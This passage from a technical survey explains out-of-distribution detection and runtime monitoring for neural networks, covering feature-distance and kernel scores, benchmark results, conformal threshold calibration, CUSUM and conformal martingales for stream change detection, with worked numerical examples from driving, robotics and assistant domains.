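M(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share, which accounts for features that vary together. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the mean, and each coordinate is ordinary on its own. But their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2.4 and 45, because the two features almost never differ by as much as they do in the second point.

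For ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the means and the matrix take about 25 MB. The method assumes that every class forms a cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape, which may be false.

The k-nearest-neighbour score (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) makes no such assumption. It stores the training features, usually scaled to length 1, and scores a new input by its distance to its k-th nearest stored neighbour. Storing the features of all 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1K, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, would take about 10 GB of memory, but engineers can reduce this by storing only a sample.

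ViM, short for virtual-logit matching (Wang and colleagues, 2022), combines features and logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary and measures the length r of the part of z that lies outside them. It multiplies r by a constant α, chosen to match the typical size of the largest logit, and treats the result as the logit of an additional class, "unfamiliar". The score is the softmax probability of that class:

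e^(αr) / (e^(αr) + Σ_i e^(l_i))

This gives the same ranking as αr + E(x), so ViM amounts to the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features. It needs one matrix multiplication per image.

### A giraffe in a classifier of horses and cows

An invented example shows how these scores can disagree. A classifier has two features and two classes, horses and cows. The horse logit is twice the first feature, and the cow logit is twice the second. The mean features are (3, 1) for horses and (1, 3) for cows. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5.

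| Input | Features | Logits (horse, cow) | Maximum softmax | Energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical horse | (3, 1) | 6, 2 | 0.98 | −6.0 | 0 |
| Horse half hidden by a fence | (2.1, 1.9) | 4.2, 3.8 | 0.60 | −4.7 | 6.5 |
| Giraffe | (6, 3.5) | 12, 7 | 0.99 | −12.0 | 61 |

A softmax threshold of 0.9 accepts the giraffe and rejects the hidden horse. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of horses have a squared distance below 9.2. A monitor with that limit rejects the giraffe and accepts the hidden horse. The energy score doesn't help here, because the giraffe's strong response makes it look more familiar than a typical horse.

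The softmax value measures how much higher the classifier scores one class than the other, and the giraffe looks much more like a horse than a cow. The distance measures how closely the features resemble any training class. An engineer needs both measures to catch ambiguous images as well as new animals.

Scaling the features to length 1 would make this giraffe hard to tell from a horse, because its direction differs from that of the mean horse by 12 degrees and horses themselves vary by about 9. With thousands of features, an unknown object is more likely to have an unusual direction too. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports a real giraffe that an object detector labelled "horse" with a confidence of 0.96. The paper uses a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features to rank each detection among known objects, with 0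 the most unusual. The giraffe scored 0.002 and a real horse scored 0.92.

### Boxes around activations

Researchers in formal methods developed a different kind of monitor, which records the network's internal states on the training data and rejects everything else. In 2018, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka recorded which neurons of a layer were on or off for each training input. A new input raises an alarm if its pattern differs from every recorded pattern by more than a chosen number of neurons. In 2020, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling replaced the on-off patterns with boxes. They split the training data of each class into clusters and stored the minimum and maximum values of every monitored neuron for each cluster.

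A box gives only a yes or no. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, turn it into a score by counting violations:

score(x, k) = min over the boxes of class k of (number of features outside their limits)

A second version adds up how far the features lie outside the training ranges. Suppose the training horses had first features from 1.9 to 4.2 and second features from 0 to 2.2. The hidden horse is within both ranges and scores 0. The giraffe is outside both, by 1.8 and 1.3, so it scores 2 by count and 3.1 by distance. If the predicted class is uncertain, the method can compute the score for every class and average the results, weighted by the softmax probabilities.

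A single box ignores correlations between features, so it would accept the point (1.5, −1.5) from the Mahalanobis example if each feature had ranged from −2 to 2. Using many small boxes reduces this problem. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of boxes for each class to the square root of its number of training images, which is about 35 for a typical ImageNet class. Storing the limits for ResNet-50's 2,048 features would then take roughly 570 MB, far less than storing every training image's features but far more than storing a covariance matrix.

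### Reconstruction error and likelihood

Engineers can also train a second model on the same data and measure how well it handles the new input. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the original image and x̂ is the rebuilt one. Engineers hope that an autoencoder trained on runways will rebuild a harbour badly, but if its code is too long, it may rebuild unfamiliar images well too.

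Other generative models assign each input a probability density p(x), and −log p(x) serves as the score. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2018 that such models sometimes give a higher density to images from a different data set than to those they were trained on. The score can therefore fail badly, even though it looks like the most direct test of whether an input comes from the training distribution.

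Both approaches are wrappers, so they work without access to the monitored model but add a second network.

### Kernels on learned features

The Gaussian kernels from the earlier sections can also work on images if they measure distances between features. The autoSAFE formula would be a poor choice without changes, because its kernel tails already added up too much in five dimensions, and feature vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Methods for learned features instead use few kernels, or train the network so that distances between its features suit the kernel.

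A radial-basis-function network replaces the usual output layer with one kernel per class. In the version by van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), the score for class c is essentially

K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2σ²))

where W_c is a learned matrix, e_c is the centre of the class and σ is the kernel width. The largest K_c gives the predicted class and also measures confidence. Unlike softmax values, the scores need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. With W_c left out and a width of 1, the hidden horse would score 0.44 and the giraffe 0.0005.

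With a Gaussian-process output layer, the monitor uses the variance of the prediction as its score. For a Gaussian kernel k, this variance is

v(x) = 1 − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ

where kₓ holds the kernel values between the new input and every training record, K holds those between the training records, and s² is the noise variance. With a single record and no noise, this becomes 1 − k². One kernel width away from the record, the variance is 0.63. At three widths it is above 0.999, almost the same as if there were no data at all. The exact formula requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training record, which is impractical for a million images. In 2020, Liu, Lin and colleagues approximated the kernel with a fixed number of random features, so that the matrix no longer grows with the data.

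Both designs need a network that keeps unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones in feature space, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the network's gradients, and Liu and colleagues limit the norm of its weight matrices. Both changes require retraining the model, which may be impossible if a supplier delivers the component already trained.

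Fang and colleagues applied kernel principal component analysis (PCA) to this task in 2024. The method works on a network that has already been trained. It maps the network's features into a space defined by a kernel, finds the main directions of the training data there, and scores an input by how much of its mapped features those directions fail to reproduce. Shin and Kim (2026) describe it in *Don't Replace, Complement* as a non-linear extension of the idea behind ViM. With a random-feature approximation, the computation per image does not depend on the number of training images, as it does in a nearest-neighbour search.

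### Near and far inputs

Benchmarks divide unfamiliar images into two groups. "Far" images, such as close-ups of textures, have little in common with the training classes. "Near" images show new classes that resemble known ones. The table gives the AUROC on ImageNet-1K for ResNet-50 and for ViT-B/16, an image classifier based on the transformer architecture. The row for boxes comes from Yahiaoui and colleagues, and the other rows come from Shin and Kim. Where the two papers test the same method, their results differ by up to about 0.03, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

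| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mahalanobis, scaled features | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Boxes, averaged over classes | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

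Several methods reach 0.93 or more on far images, but none exceeds 0.82 on near ones. Even the best method therefore misranks almost one near pair in five. Shin and Kim argue that near images are harder to detect because they activate the features typical of their predicted class much as real members of that class would, whereas far images largely do not.

They propose a supplement to existing scores for detecting near images. For each class, they select 16 directions in feature space that are especially active and measure the Mahalanobis distance only within that subspace. Adding this signal to an existing score improved detection of near images for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tried, and computing it takes less than a microsecond per image. But the gains are often modest for scores that were already good. Mahalanobis with scaled features rose from 0.80 to 0.81 on ViT-B/16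 and from 0.75 to 0.78 on ResNet-50.

The ranking of detectors also depends on the network. Plain Mahalanobis is close to guessing on near images with ResNet-50 but is among the better methods with ViT-B/16. ASH, which removes or rescales part of the activations, has the highest score on far images of the 18 detectors Shin and Kim compared on ResNet-50 (0.96), but its score falls to 0.52 on ViT-B/16. Engineers therefore can't pick a detector from a published table unless the table covers their network, and they have to repeat the comparison when the network changes.

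Which score works best also depends on the data. In a test on microscope images, *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025) found that energy and related scores did better on unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, while a score based on the feature residual, which ViM also uses, excelled on inputs far from it.

These comparisons leave out the kernel methods, so the table gives no reason to prefer or reject them. Shin and Kim's 18 detectors do not include kernel PCA, and networks with a kernel output layer fall outside a test of detectors added to already trained classifiers. Near benchmarks can also contain mistakes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes test sets that label a class "unfamiliar" even though the detector's reference data include it.

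### Familiar content in poor conditions

There is less evidence on covariate shift alone, because the far image sets usually change both the content and the look. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, Yahiaoui and colleagues built boxes from the last feature layer and then added earlier layers, which respond more to texture and colour. With three additional layers, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.90 on far images but fell from 0.80 to 0.77 on near images. This suggests that a monitor for blur or fog should probably use earlier layers than one for new kinds of objects.

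A separate, general-purpose vision model can also detect unfamiliar images. Keser et al., in *Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in AD*, use a pre-trained one to compare camera images with a driving system's training images. Their method flags both fog and objects absent from the training images, such as animals.

Tests also differ in whether a detector should flag a change in appearance alone. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2023) proposed tests in which a detector should accept known objects in a new style and reject only new content. But if an ODD requires clear weather, its monitor must flag fog even when the objects are familiar. The same detector can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other.

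### Several objects in one image

An object detector, such as the one for people on the landing site, returns a list of labeled boxes instead of a single label. Most monitors score each box separately, so they can flag a wrong label but not an object the detector failed to box.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) show in *FindMeIfYouCan* that a detector trained on driving scenes drew no boxes on 59% of the images with unfamiliar objects in one part of the standard benchmark. The AUROC excludes those images. The team built a new benchmark that also counts missed objects. For unknown objects similar to the training classes, the tested combinations of detectors and monitors correctly identified about 14% on average. For the most dissimilar objects, the share was about 3% with output scores and 9% with feature scores.

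Unfamiliar objects that resemble known ones are harder to flag in image classification but easier to flag in object detection. A zebra looks enough like a horse that the detector draws a box around it, so the monitor can check the label. The detector may treat a stranger object as background, in which case a box-based monitor never scores it.

Feature distances work well for objects that the detector has drawn a box around. Lee and colleagues take features from the last general-purpose stage of the detector, before the layers that serve only the known classes. They then rank each box against known objects of similar size, and treat boxes at the image border separately, because small or cut-off objects naturally have unusual features. With a detector trained on 20 everyday classes, they report an AUROC of 0.92 and 0.95 on two sets of unknown objects, and 0.95 and 0.98 with one trained on driving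 scenes. These results, which cover only objects with a box, are the best they found among methods that use no external model.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses missed pedestrians more directly. It compares the detector's features for an image with those of a large general-purpose vision model and treats low similarity as a warning. This requires running the second model, but it works even when the detector has not drawn a bounding box.

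Even basic feature scores are difficult to apply to some object detectors. Montoya and colleagues could apply only output scores to YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, because it has no separate feature vector for each object. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) instead pools a related detector's features over the whole image and applies Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and ViM scores to the pooled features. This approach is better suited to faults that affect the whole image, such as blur, than to a single unfamiliar object.

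### What "outside training" means for models trained on the web

The scores described so far assume that engineers have the training data or a good sample of it. Large language models and vision-language models, which process images and text together, learn from a substantial part of the public web. Their developers rarely publish the full data, and few topics are certain to be missing from it. For these models, an input can be "outside training" because it concerns an event that happened after the data were collected, which engineers can check with dates. It can also involve information that was never public, such as a company's part numbers, which they can detect by searching the input for terms from an internal list. Or it can differ from the smaller data set used to adapt the model to a task, which they can check with feature distances.

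In many products, the stated task is a more useful boundary than the training data. Suppose a bank has tested an assistant only on questions about accounts and cards, and a customer asks for a cake recipe. The request is outside the ODD, even though it is familiar because the model's training data surely contained thousands of recipes.

Language models provide a likelihood for text at no great cost. Perplexity is the usual summary:

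perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity would mislead the bank, because the fluent recipe request scores low while a legitimate message full of typing errors and transaction codes scores high. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) also found perplexity unreliable for summarisation and translation models. They got better results with a Mahalanobis distance on the models' internal representations, corrected for how unusual the text was in general.

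One way to detect off-task requests is to sort requests into the intents that the assistant supports and reject those that fit none. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a test with 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 requests outside all of them. The classifiers sorted the supported requests well but did poorly at recognising the others. Supported requests that resemble off-task ones are also difficult. For example, "Can I pay for a cake abroad by card?" belongs to a bank assistant's domain but shares many words with an off-task request.

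Engineers can also train a small classifier on pairs of task descriptions and requests, as Chua, Chan and Khoo did in 2024 with pairs generated by a language model. Because the classifier takes the description as input, engineers can give it a new task without retraining it. Alternatively, they can ask a large language model whether a request fits the description, but this costs more per request. In either case the monitor needs the preceding conversation, since a request such as "And for the second one?" has no recognisable topic on its own.

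Vision-language models allow a similar approach for images. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, converts images and text into vectors in the same space. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) compare the image with the name of each permitted class and apply softmax to the similarities:

score(x) = max_i e^(s_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ)

Here s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class i, and τ is a temperature. A low score means that no name fits clearly better than the rest. The list of names defines the domain, so the method needs no training images for the task, but it depends on how well the names describe the domain.

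### Odd scenes and robots

Some dangerous scenes contain only familiar objects. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) give the examples of a truck carrying traffic lights and a stop sign printed on a billboard. Measuring each object's distance from the training data would probably not flag these scenes, because the danger comes from how the objects relate. The team used an object detector to describe the scene in words, then asked a language model whether anything in it could mislead the vehicle. A vision-language model can do both steps from the image.

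Such an answer can take seconds, which is too long for a check on every camera frame. In 2024, Sinha and colleagues split the work into two stages. The fast first stage compares a vector describing the current scene with vectors from normal operation. The second stage runs only if the scene looks unusual, and uses a large language model to decide whether the robot should switch to a fallback.

Vision-language models can also detect when a robot stops making progress on a task. The monitor of planned actions in the previous section would miss a robot that keeps making the same wrong plan, so Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) combined that kind of check with a vision-language model that analyzes video of the task.

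These models can take into account problems that nobody listed in advance. But their answers can change with the wording of the question, and unusual scenes are often harmless. Engineers have to measure false alarms and false acceptances on recorded scenes, as they would for any other score.

### Choosing by input, access and cost

The memory figures in this table are for ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

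| Input and concern | Access to the model | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with blur, haze or bad exposure | None | Brightness, saturation, entropy, edges | A few simple operations per pixel |
| Images, ambiguous class | Output | Maximum softmax, energy | Almost none |
| Images, new content | Features | Mahalanobis, ViM | About one matrix multiplication; up to 25 MB |
| Images, new content | Features | Nearest neighbours | A search; up to 10 GB |
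| Images, new content | Activations | Boxes | Many comparisons; about 570 MB for one layer |
| Images, new content | Features | Kernel PCA | A kernel mapping and a projection |
| Images, new content | Control over training | Radial-basis-function or Gaussian-process output layer | Retraining; little extra during operation |
| Images, no access to the model | None | Reconstruction error, likelihood | A second network |
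| Objects that have a box | Features inside each box | Mahalanobis, ranked by box size | One distance per box |
| Pedestrians without a box | Features | Comparison with a general vision model | A large second network |
| Requests to an assistant | None | Intent or task-description classifier | A small model per request |
| Text unlike the data for a task | Internal representations | Mahalanobis | One distance per text |
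| Odd scenes, robot progress | None | Vision-language model | Up to seconds per query |

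## Setting the alarm threshold and watching a stream over time

A familiarity score, such as the affinity from the kernel method or a feature distance with its sign reversed, means little by itself. Engineers have to choose an alarm threshold, and they need to know how often it will reject inputs from inside the domain.

### A threshold with a stated error rate

Split-conformal calibration sets the threshold from held-out records, which come from inside the domain but played no part in building the monitor. Engineers first choose a false-exclusion budget ε, such as 5%. They compute the scores of n held-out records and sort them from lowest to highest. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

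k = ⌊ε(n + 1)⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. The monitor rejects any input that scores below it.

With 99 records and a budget of 5%, k is ⌊0.05 × 100⌋ = 5. If the six lowest scores are 0.31, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.64, the threshold is the fifth lowest, 0.61. The monitor rejects a new input with a score of 0.60 and accepts one with 0.62.

This keeps the budget because a new input from inside the domain, if it comes from the same source as the 99 records, is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all are sorted by score. It falls below the threshold only if it lands in one of the lowest five places, which has a probability of 5%. In general, the probability is at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than ε. The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any score, however the values are distributed. It requires the records and the new input to be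 exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

A smaller budget ε requires more records, because the method works only if k is at least 1, so n must be at least 1/ε − 1. That is 19 records for a budget of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%.

Christensen and colleagues set the threshold of their kernel boundary this way. The held-out records keep their duplicates, so they reflect how often each condition occurs in operation. The tool scores them after any shrinking of the boundary around known outside points. In tests on artificial domains, with 250 to 2,500 calibration records and 20 repetitions, the observed rates stayed near the targets of 1%, 5% and 10%. Rounding explains part of the remaining difference. With 250 calibration records and a budget of 1%, k is 2, and 2/251 is about 0.8%.

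### What the guarantee covers

The budget holds on average over all possible calibration sets, but a single set can give a rate above or below it. With 99 records and a budget of 5%, nine out of ten calibration sets give a true rate between about 2% and 9%. With 999 records, the range narrows to roughly 4–6%. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) studies a detector for manipulated images that was calibrated on 5,000 images for a target of 5%. It reports a rate of 5.58% on another 5,000 images, and chance could explain a difference of that size.

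The guarantee covers only false exclusion. Suppose a faulty monitor ignores its input and outputs a random number as the score. Calibration would still give it a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would detect only 5% of the inputs from outside the domain. To estimate what share of outside inputs a monitor detects, engineers have to test it on examples of such inputs.

The guarantee also depends on future inputs resembling the calibration records. When they did not, the kernel monitor for vertical collision avoidance rejected 41% of the permitted test points, although its false-alarm limit was 10%.

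### Rare exits and frequent frames

Even a threshold that meets its target false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 input in 10,000 lies outside the domain, and a monitor detects 95% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Of a million inputs, 100 come from outside the domain and cause 95 alarms, while the other 999,900 cause 49,995 false alarms. Only about 0.2% of the 50,090 alarms are real, so an operator would have to check more than 500 alarms, on average, to find one input from outside the domain.

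Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.01% while detection stayed at 95%. Calibrating a threshold for that rate takes more than 10,000 records, and a stricter threshold usually lowers the detection rate.

The right threshold also depends on the number of decisions per hour. A camera that delivers ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means 360 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a per-frame rate of 1/36,000 and at least 35,999 calibration records. An hour of driving supplies that many frames, but they all show the same weather and much the same road, so they provide little evidence of how the score will vary on another day.

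Engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating on whole runs. They take the lowest score from each of n successful runs and use the k-th lowest as the threshold. The budget then limits the probability of any false alarm during a run, however strongly the frames within it are correlated. This takes a lot of data, because each run counts as only one record. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, had five real calibration runs, too few for a 10% threshold, since by the formula above five runs allow a budget of 1/6 (about 17%) at best. The guarantee still covers only runs like the recorded ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) restricts its bound on false alarms to successful runs under familiar conditions, and measures performance under changed conditions by experiment.

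### Waiting for more evidence

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is a persistence rule, which raises an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. The table uses invented percentages to show the average wait for an alarm at ten frames a second, assuming the frames are independent.

| Situation | Suspicious frames | One frame is enough | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | 5% | 2 seconds | 14 minutes |
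| Light fog | 30% | 0.3 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Dense fog | 95% | 0.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The rule makes false alarms about 400 times rarer and barely delays the alarm in dense fog, but it reacts slowly to light fog.

Consecutive frames in a real stream are not independent. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a simulated car approaching a speed-limit sign that the monitor's autoencoder reconstructed badly, so the frames looked strange until the car had passed it. At 10 frames per second, a sign like this in view for two seconds produces 20 suspicious frames in a row, and a rule that requires three in a row before raising an alarm does not prevent the false alarm.

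A persistence rule also treats a barely suspicious frame and an extremely strange one alike. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, uses the size of the score. For a strangeness score x_t, it computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − δ)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set the allowance δ above the usual score, so that S keeps returning to zero in normal operation. In the following invented example, normal scores average 1, δ is 1.5 and τ is 4. The conditions change at frame 5.

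| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

CUSUM raises the alarm at frame 8, the fourth frame after the change. A monitor that checked each frame separately against a limit of 3 would have raised no alarm. CUSUM therefore suits small, lasting changes, such as the vibration from a worn sensor mount.

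A higher τ increases the detection delay but reduces false alarms. For independent frames, the delay grows roughly in proportion to τ, while the average time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially. When its assumptions hold, CUSUM can therefore make false alarms much rarer with only a small increase in delay.

Classical CUSUM uses the score's distributions before and after the change, but engineers rarely know the distribution after it. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that without this knowledge, the average detection delay rose from 8.2 to 12.4 time steps. The false-alarm rate stayed stable because it depends only on the distribution before the change.

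A per-frame false-alarm rate is an awkward target for a monitor that runs continuously. *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, 2025) gives the two usual alternatives. Engineers can require the average time until a false alarm to exceed some value, such as 100 hours, though a false alarm will then almost certainly happen eventually. Or they can require the probability of ever raising a false alarm to stay below α, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee is much stronger, but it makes detection slower.

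### Betting that something has changed

Conformal martingales can provide the stronger guarantee. For each new input, the monitor computes a p-value, the share of calibration records that are at least as strange as the input. The p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small values become more common after a shift.

The monitor then places an imaginary bet on small p-values. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor such as

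0.5 / √p

A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. The factor averages exactly 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the bet has no expected gain while conditions stay the same. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm at a wealth of 100. Starting from a wealth of 1, three p-values of 0.01 in a row are enough to trigger it, because 5³ is 125.

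The longer the system has been operating normally, the more low p-values it takes to raise an alarm. The factor that multiplies wealth at each frame averages 1 in normal operation, but it is below 1 for three quarters of the p-values, and wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per frame. After ten seconds at ten frames a second, wealth is around 4 billionths, and reaching 100 takes about 15 frames with p = 0.01. After an hour of normal driving, it takes more than 4,300 such frames, or about seven minutes.

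*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing the initial wealth among an endless series of bettors, one of which starts at each step. Each bettor holds its share as cash until its turn, so one that starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The shares add up to 1, which preserves the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Later bettors get smaller shares, so the delay still grows with the time before the shift, but only logarithmically. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this kind of false-alarm control can avoid logarithmic growth.

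One test of the method used ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial noise, blur and other corruptions. The monitor scored each image by the uncertainty of an image classifier's output and had 1,000 clean images for reference. The stream switched to corrupted images after 8,000 clean ones. The median delay in detecting the switch was 51 images for the new method and 245 for an earlier method by Shaer and colleagues, which adjusts a single bet over time.

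Some conformal martingales add every new input to their reference set, so after a shift, the shifted inputs gradually make each other look normal. Both methods in this comparison keep the reference set fixed.

A fixed set causes a subtler problem, because reusing it makes the p-values depend on each other. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, work out the exact dependence. Sort n calibration scores, which leaves n + 1 gaps for a new score to fall into. If nothing has changed, the probability that new input number t falls into gap j is

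(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is the number of earlier inputs that fell into the same gap. With nine calibration scores, the first input has a 10% chance of falling into the lowest gap. If it does, the second has a chance of 2/11, or 18%, because the first result suggests that the gap is wide. A monitor that keeps betting as if the chance were 10% can win without any shift. Kuang and Xia use the corrected probabilities to keep the bets fair.

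Their correction helps most when calibration data are scarce. In a test on small images that were severely corrupted from the first image onwards, with 30 calibration images, their main method needed 23 test images to reach an 80% chance of detection. The method by Shaer and colleagues, which instead subtracts a safety margin from every bet, needed 3,757. With 50 calibration images, their main method needed 20 test images and Shaer and colleagues' method needed 94.

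More monitoring time cannot fully make up for too few calibration records. Kuang and Xia prove an upper limit on the probability of detection for any method that controls false alarms without assumptions about the distribution. For example, suppose the score is normally distributed and shifts by half a standard deviation. With 20 calibration records and α = 5%, no such method can have more than a 72% chance of detecting the shift, even if it runs forever.

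Some published monitors have no proof for their false-alarm limits. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs 50 overlapping martingales against one frozen reference set. It calls its false-alarm limits nominal because it doesn't prove that the bets stay fair when the monitor reuses that set, and it checks the limits only over the test periods.

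### Detection delay in a simulated emergency stop

Cai and Koutsoukos tested conformal martingales in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped vehicle from about 100 m away. A neural network estimated the distance from camera images at 20 frames a second, and a controller used the estimate to brake. The training images included precipitation from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Precipitation rose gradually in each test run, staying below 20 in 108 runs and exceeding 20 in the other 92. In one of those 92 runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed.

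The faster of Cai and Koutsoukos's two monitors uses support vector data description with a neural network as the mapping. An image's strangeness score is its distance from the centre. The monitor compares this score with those of 2,040 calibration images to get a p-value, then computes a martingale over the last N frames. The sliding window keeps losses from earlier frames from accumulating, but the guarantee from Ville's inequality no longer holds. Consecutive frames are also correlated, so Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by experiment.

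| Frames in window | Threshold (log scale) | Runs with a false alarm | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 of 108 | 15.1 frames (0.76 s) |
| 5 | 9 | 1 of 108 | 20.9 frames (1.04 s) |
| 10 | 12 | 1 of 108 | 14.4 frames (0.72 s) |
| 10 | 14 | 0 of 108 | 17.8 frames (0.89 s) |
| 20 | 16 | 1 of 108 | 12.0 frames (0.60 s) |
| 20 | 17 | 0 of 108 | 13.3 frames (0.66 s) |

The monitor detected the heavier precipitation in all 92 runs. For each window length, the higher threshold removed a false alarm but lengthened the delay. At 95 km/h, a car travels about 17.5 m in the 0.66 seconds before the fallback can begin. Part of the delay occurs because the weather changes slowly, and an image at a precipitation of 21 looks much like one at 19.

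The false-alarm counts are weaker evidence than they seem. The one normal run described in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were about as long, the 108 runs total about 13 minutes of driving. Having no false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same runs they report.

Their other monitor uses a variational autoencoder, which generates N variations of each image and measures how much they differ from the original. Its average delays ranged from 17.6 to 19.8 frames. With N = 20, it took 75 milliseconds per image on their computer, too slow for images arriving every 50 milliseconds. The faster monitor took about 2 milliseconds.

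A detector that ranks abnormal scores above normal ones well can still be slow to raise an alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which compares detectors on simulated control tasks, the detector with the best AUROC took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm in episodes of 334 steps. Its threshold was the highest strangeness score on held-out normal data (k = 1, the strictest choice). Many abnormal scores were higher than normal scores at the same point in an episode but stayed below that threshold until late in the episode.

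A detector can also look accurate because failed runs usually last longer than successful ones. *EgoOddball* (2026) tested for this in Sentinel, the system by Agia, Sinha and colleagues that checks whether a robot's successive plans agree and adds up its score over the run. The paper replaced the score with a clock that raises an alarm when a run takes longer than 95% of the successful calibration runs. The clock reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of failed and successful runs it classified correctly) of 0.89 to 1.00, and no version of Sentinel was reliably better. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the plan check scored only 0.49 to 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. Reports of detection delays should include such a clock for comparison.

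### Comparing a window of inputs with the reference data

Sometimes every single input looks normal but the stream as a whole doesn't. If the shuttle's speed sensor sticks at 12 km/h, every reading lies well inside the domain. A kernel two-sample test can detect this because it compares a group of recent inputs with a group of reference inputs. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 · mean k(x, y)

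Here x and x′ run over the reference inputs, y and y′ over the recent ones, and k is a kernel. Suppose the reference speeds are 10, 11, 12 and 13 km/h, and k is a Gaussian kernel with a width of 1 km/h. Four recent readings of 12 km/h give a score of 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.59 ≈ 0.34. Recent readings of 10, 11, 12 and 13 km/h would give 0. Windows from normal operation usually score above 0 too, because a small sample rarely matches the reference exactly, so engineers must calibrate a threshold.

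With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical, so any change in distribution is detectable in principle, given enough data. A larger window can detect subtler changes but takes longer to fill with new data. At ten frames a second, a 100-frame window takes ten seconds to contain only new conditions.

Computing the MMD directly takes time that grows with the square of the number of inputs. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun approximate the kernel with random features, so that each input becomes a short list of numbers and the MMD becomes the distance between two averages. At each step, their algorithm compares the latest 2, 4, 8 and so on inputs with everything before them, so no one has to choose a single window size. Its basic version uses the stream's own past instead of reference data. This is convenient for finding changes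 but risky for guarding a domain, because a shuttle that starts its day in fog would get no alarm while the fog lasted.
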